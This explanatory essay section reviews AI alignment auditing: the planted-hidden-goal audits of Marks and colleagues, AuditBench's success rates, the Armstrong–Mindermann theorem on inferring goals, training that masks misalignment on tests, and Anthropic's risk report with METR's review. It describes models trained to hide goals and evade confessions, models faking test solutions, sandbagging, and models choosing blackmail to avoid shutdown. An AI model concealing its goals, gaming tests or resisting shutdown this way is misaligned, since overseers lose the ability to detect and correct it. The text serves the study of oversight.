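The best argument for open-ended red-teaming is that it finds failures nobody had specified. One report in the invited round seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have caught this error. Many of the highest-scoring reports also succeeded because of weaknesses in the grading, and the researchers learned from this that their measure of harm was unreliable.

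A fixed set of attacks makes models easier to compare, but developers can train against it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public attacks to work less well for this reason, and adapted most of the attacks they used. Standards would be more useful if they specified what testers report, including their skill, hours, access and success criterion, and let testers choose which attacks to try.

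## Audits for hidden goals and the case that a model is aligned

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or habits its developers did not intend. Auditors try to learn what the model tends to do, and why, when nobody is attacking it, while red-teamers look for prompts that defeat a safeguard. Audits of real models are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the auditors should have found. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues therefore trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. They then asked four teams, who knew neither the goal nor the training, to investigate the model.

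### Four teams and one planted goal

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide its goal when people asked about it.

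The model also began to exploit flaws that it had only read about, which is a good reason to describe it as having a goal. A list of learned habits would not have expanded by itself to include these flaws, but a model that does whatever it believes reward models score highly would act on everything it had read about them. The unrewarded flaws therefore served the same purpose as the moved coin in CoinRun, which distinguished between two goals that had fitted the training equally well.

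The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying unusual prompts to expose the goal, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into patterns that people can often interpret.

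Access seems to have made the difference, but the restricted group had only one team, so skill or luck could also explain the result. The training data was an unusually good source of clues because it included documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. If a frontier model acquired a bad goal by accident, auditors might not find such explicit clues.

Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that requires neither weights nor training data. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model that has learned to conceal information as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. An auditor can do this only if the developer allows prompts outside the usual chat format, which "black-box access" may or may not include.

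### AI agents as auditors

Human auditors can play this game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues had AI agents audit the same model instead. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models. Nearly all of the testing was on versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter their users, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expect. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers added one of two kinds of concealment training. One gave the model evasive answers to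 imitate, and the other also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model, then listed ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on every model with each set of tools. The table gives some of the success rates.

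| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

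Without the helper, the first three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text completion, the agent never tried it.

How the researchers trained a model mattered even more. The auditor, using raw-text completion and a helper, found 86.6% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents and been trained to conceal them only with evasive answers. In models that had learned the behaviours from demonstrations and been penalised for confessing, the average over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a frontier model that is hiding a goal.

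Tools that examine a model's internals did worse than the best prompting techniques. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose training had penalised confessions, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Their benefit also varied between behaviours. The auditor discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with an "activation oracle", a model that describes another model's activations in words. But no internal tool helped the auditor discover that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the model write users' messages, because the imaginary users said that they worked at Anthropic.

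Internal evidence can also be misleading, or useless without the right hypothesis. Models steered towards honesty often claimed faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. For the model that faked programming solutions, sparse autoencoders picked out patterns related to the format of programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

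The auditor had ten guesses, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so these success rates do not show how often it would report one in a model that had none. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and the auditor finds nothing. If the auditor detects 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 4.5%, or to about 8% if it detects only 22%.

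Running the same audit again may add little, because an auditor tends to miss the same things each time. Auditors using ordinary chat detected a model's strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, they detected the concern for animals in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Combining different tools is therefore more promising than repeating one.

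Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that emerges in ordinary training. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might also do much better. Taylor and colleagues ran another set of auditing games in 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### One policy, many goals

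Even an auditor who knew everything a model would ever do could not deduce its goal from that alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for the problem of working out what people want from what they do. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's skills and all its biases. The agent's policy π, its choice of action in each situation, is then

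π = p(R).

An observer sees the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. But every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward.

Imagine a chatbot that gives good answers and refuses to explain how to make poisons. The obvious explanation is that it wants to help people without harming anyone, and that it plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations that fit any behaviour just as well:

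- The reward is zero for everything, and the planner always produces this policy. The chatbot wants nothing.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the chatbot actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The chatbot wants to do exactly what it does.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the chatbot does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. The chatbot wants to do anything except what it does, and fails every time.

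Changing both signs works for any explanation. If −p is the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A chatbot that competently tries to help people therefore behaves exactly like one that wants to hurt them and gets everything backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough to identify what the agent wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The policy is easy to calculate from these two, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs contain almost nothing except the policy, so they are close to the minimum complexity. A sensible explanation also has to separate the agent's mistakes from its wishes, which they argue makes it more complex. Changing the signs of both the planner and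 the reward gives a pair about as simple as the original. These results about simplicity are less rigorous than the basic theorem because they assume a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition.

It matters which explanation is right because the planner can change. If more training makes the chatbot better at planning, the one that means well becomes more helpful and the one that gets everything backwards becomes dangerous. While the planner stays the same, an auditor who knew the whole policy could predict every action without knowing the goal. But real auditors see only a small part of the policy, so they have to rely on some idea of the goal to predict the rest.

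Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which they cannot get from observation. People routinely make such assumptions about one another and often agree about who is acting irrationally. An auditor could assume that a model good at other tasks is also good at pursuing its own goals. This would exclude the chatbot that wants to hurt people and always fails, but not one that behaves well for now because it expects a better opportunity to hurt them later.

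Evidence from inside the model can narrow the choice further, because the theorem concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. If researchers found that a network predicts the results of several plans and compares them, "it has no goal" would be a poor description of the network. Knowing how a model was trained also helps. Marks and colleagues could say a good deal about their model's goal because they knew the text it was trained on and which behaviour they had rewarded.

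Someone still has to decide which internal quantity counts as the goal, and attempts to explain trained networks completely have succeeded only with very small ones. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability researchers used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks, but now put more effort into work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that auditors may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

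### Training on something like the test

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes the test a source of distribution shift. Developers can also weaken a test by training a model on situations that resemble it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*.

One set of tests put a model in fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by unethical means. In one, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over the three tests.

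The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but this lowered its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training it fell to about 1%. However, the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

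Training on ethical advice worked better. In these examples, a user faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice based on Anthropic's "constitution", a statement of how Claude should behave and why. The model itself has no decision to make and no tools to use. About 3 million tokens of advice worked roughly as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

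The subject of the conversations doesn't explain this success. When the researchers skipped the last data-preparation step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the model chose unethically 19% of the time. They think the model learned more from the reasons in the answers than from the example of good conduct. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

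Two models may therefore get the same low score on a test, such as choosing blackmail in 1% of cases, one because it has learned to handle this kind of dilemma and the other because its behaviour has improved more generally. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training did include dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone when tested, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides misalignment from a test without removing much of it.

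The results with ethical advice are encouraging evidence for a broader claim about the model's behaviour, but they do not establish what its goal is. A model might do well because it cares about the principles in the constitution, or because it is very good at working out what a principled assistant would do. Either kind of model would probably pass the same audits. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations where Claude Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action.

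By December 2026, Lindsey's overall assessment was that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Other Anthropic research was more positive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

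These findings are compatible, because generalizing from one deception benchmark to another is a fairly small step, whereas shaping a model's character is meant to affect its behavior in every kind of situation. Anthropic also cautions that audits such as Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

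### A safety case for Claude

No single audit or benchmark can show that a model is safe, so developers have begun to combine their evidence in safety cases. A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It then breaks this into narrower claims that would together justify it, each with its own evidence. This structure lets critics look for the weakest claim and work out how much of the argument depends on it.

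An early example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings was "low", one step higher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims:

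| Subject | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Ability to act covertly | The models are unlikely to have strong abilities of this kind |
| 2. Known misalignment | Expected harm is low |
| 3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist |
| 4. Unknown misalignment that is severe but appears only in some contexts | Expected harm is low |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to be mitigated |
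| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| 7. Anthropic's analysis of possible threats | Sufficient |
| 8. Misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Risk is low |

The third claim comes closest to a claim about the models' goals. Anthropic supports it with four arguments: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment of the finished models. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" from each of two arguments, "somewhat unlikely" from each of the other two, and "very unlikely" from all four together.

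Whether this step is justified depends on how independent the arguments are. Suppose, for illustration, that each argument has a 30% chance of looking equally reassuring when a model is severely misaligned. If the arguments fail independently, the chance that all four mislead is 0.3⁴, about 0.8%. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and assessing a new model depends on much the same ability. If one kind of concealment could defeat all four arguments, the chance that they all mislead could be close to 30%.

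Anthropic lists several ways its case might be wrong. The models might act covertly better, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Relevant abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow.

### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They therefore checked the company's reasoning but ran no tests of their own on the models. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the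 company's comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

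Agreement about the rating therefore hides a disagreement about the evidence. In simplified form, the risk is a product of three probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(capable, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if both are true. The total risk is 0.05%. Someone who trusts the alignment training more and the limits on capability less might use 1%, 10% and 50%, and get the same total.

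If the next model's chance of being capable enough rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the first estimate becomes 2.5% and the second 0.25%. METR's reasoning resembles the first, so its agreement that the risk was low in the summer of 2026 gives little reassurance about a much more capable successor. To keep the first estimate at 0.05%, Anthropic would need evidence that the product of the other two factors is fifty times smaller, for example that the chance of severe misalignment is 0.2% instead of 10%. An auditor who would have detected 58% of hidden behaviours and finds nothing lowers that chance only to about 4.5%.
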